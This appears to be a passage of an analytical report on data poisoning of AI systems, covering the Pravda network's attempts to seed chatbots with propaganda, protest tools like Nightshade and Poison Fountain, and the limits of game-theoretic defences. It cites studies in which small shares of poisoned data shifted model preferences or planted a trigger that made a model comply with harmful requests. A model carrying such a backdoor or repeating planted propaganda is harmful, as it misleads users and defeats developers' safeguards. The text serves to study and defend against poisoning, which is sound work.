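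### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official sites. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, a company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the network kept publishing.

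The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, believes the network is trying to influence language models, partly because its websites are hard for people to use. The group named this tactic "LLM grooming" in a report, which it summarised in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, citing Bloomberg, describes leaked plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Staff would edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms.

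The best-known evidence of an effect is an audit by the company NewsGuard. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. They describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, so the figure provides little evidence about effects on training. NewsGuard tested chatbots again in January 2026 and found that some had improved while others still spread false claims, according to La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales*.

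Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots citing the network in only two of 30 queries, but their test counted citations, whereas NewsGuard counted repeated claims. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. The estimate multiplies several rough figures, including survey results and Google search trends, and it measures exposure from any cause.

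To show an effect on training, researchers would have to compare two otherwise identical models, only one of which had trained on the articles. Outsiders can't do that with commercial chatbots, but they can roughly estimate the scale. If the 15 million articles average 500 tokens, all of them pass the filters, and a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, the network would supply 0.05% of the data. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data making up only 0.01% of the training data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the attacker's brand from 52.5% to 71.2%. But after clean post-training, that preference was only 3.3 points above an unpoisoned model's. The network could have more influence on obscure topics or in smaller languages, where it may supply much of the available text.

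Some developers have already responded. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. Because they filtered by source, they didn't need to judge each article.

### Poison as protest

Some poisoners want to change how developers behave. *Nightshade* (2023) presents a tool that subtly alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong meaning for particular words. The researchers hoped that artists could use the threat of poisoning to encourage developers to license pictures from their owners. If a company saves 10 by taking pictures without permission, it will pay for licences only if it expects poison and filtering to cost it more than 10. Experiments show that the tool can work on image generators, but not that it has damaged a commercial model or led to a licence.

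Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, aims to sabotage AI models by getting companies' crawlers to collect poisoned data. Futurism relays a source's claim that the group's members work for major US AI companies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that other protesters discuss flooding the web with false or machine-written text. It says developers' filtering makes commercial models hard to poison, but that specialised systems, such as those in hospitals and banks, are more exposed because they often use narrower data and fewer checks. None of these reports measures damage to a released model.

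Protesters may also underestimate how much data they need to poison. An essay in the SoylentNews post *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form* states that 250 documents could compromise the outputs of models of any size. In the study, though, the 250 documents affected only text that followed the trigger, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. To make a model worse for everyone, protesters would need to poison a substantial share of its training data.

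### Checking the theory's assumptions

Many of the repeated games assume that the learner knows the attacker's payoffs, but on the web it usually doesn't. The Pravda network's aims must be inferred, artists may want licences, and some protesters want to do damage for its own sake. Registered users can have hidden motives too, but a company that pays people to rate answers at least controls part of what they gain.

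The learner must also recognise the same attacker from one round to the next. A website's domain partly identifies the source, which is how TildeOpen's developers could exclude the Pravda network. The domain is less useful when the same claims reach Wikipedia or the comment section of a legitimate website. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and look for text that appears between one crawl and the next. Feedback has a clearer history when it is tied to accounts, although one attacker can open many.

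Punishment is hard to make credible on the web. Sanctions didn't stop the Pravda network, and a developer that permanently blocks a website has nothing left to threaten it with. In the trimming game, the learner also had to tolerate some poison so that the attacker had something to lose. A company can ban a registered user or ignore their ratings, but if a new account costs $1, a ban costs the user little more than that.

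Delay weakens the threat further. The trimming example required a discount factor of at least 0.8. If an attacker discounts the future by 10% a month, monthly feedback updates give a discount factor of 0.9 per round, and the threat can work. With six months between model releases, the factor falls to 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, so the attacker does better by cheating.

Several defences assume that the learner can discard a bad round and retrain with little compute. This is realistic for training on feedback, where a company can save the model before each update and restore it if there is a problem. Removing poison after pretraining may mean starting from scratch. In either case, the company first has to notice the problem.

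The last assumption is that the amount of poison is limited. Nobody can enforce a limit across the web. The time-based certificates for news headlines could withstand attacks lasting six to nine months, but the Pravda network's German site has been publishing since June 2023, which is far longer. Certificates are a better fit for feedback, because a company can cap how much it accepts from each account. This includes the certificates of Bose and colleagues, which were developed with human feedback in mind.

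Even so, the cap has to be strict. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), an attacker poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model then complied more than 90% of the time when the trigger appeared. Nine accounts could have supplied those 90 examples under a cap of ten per user.
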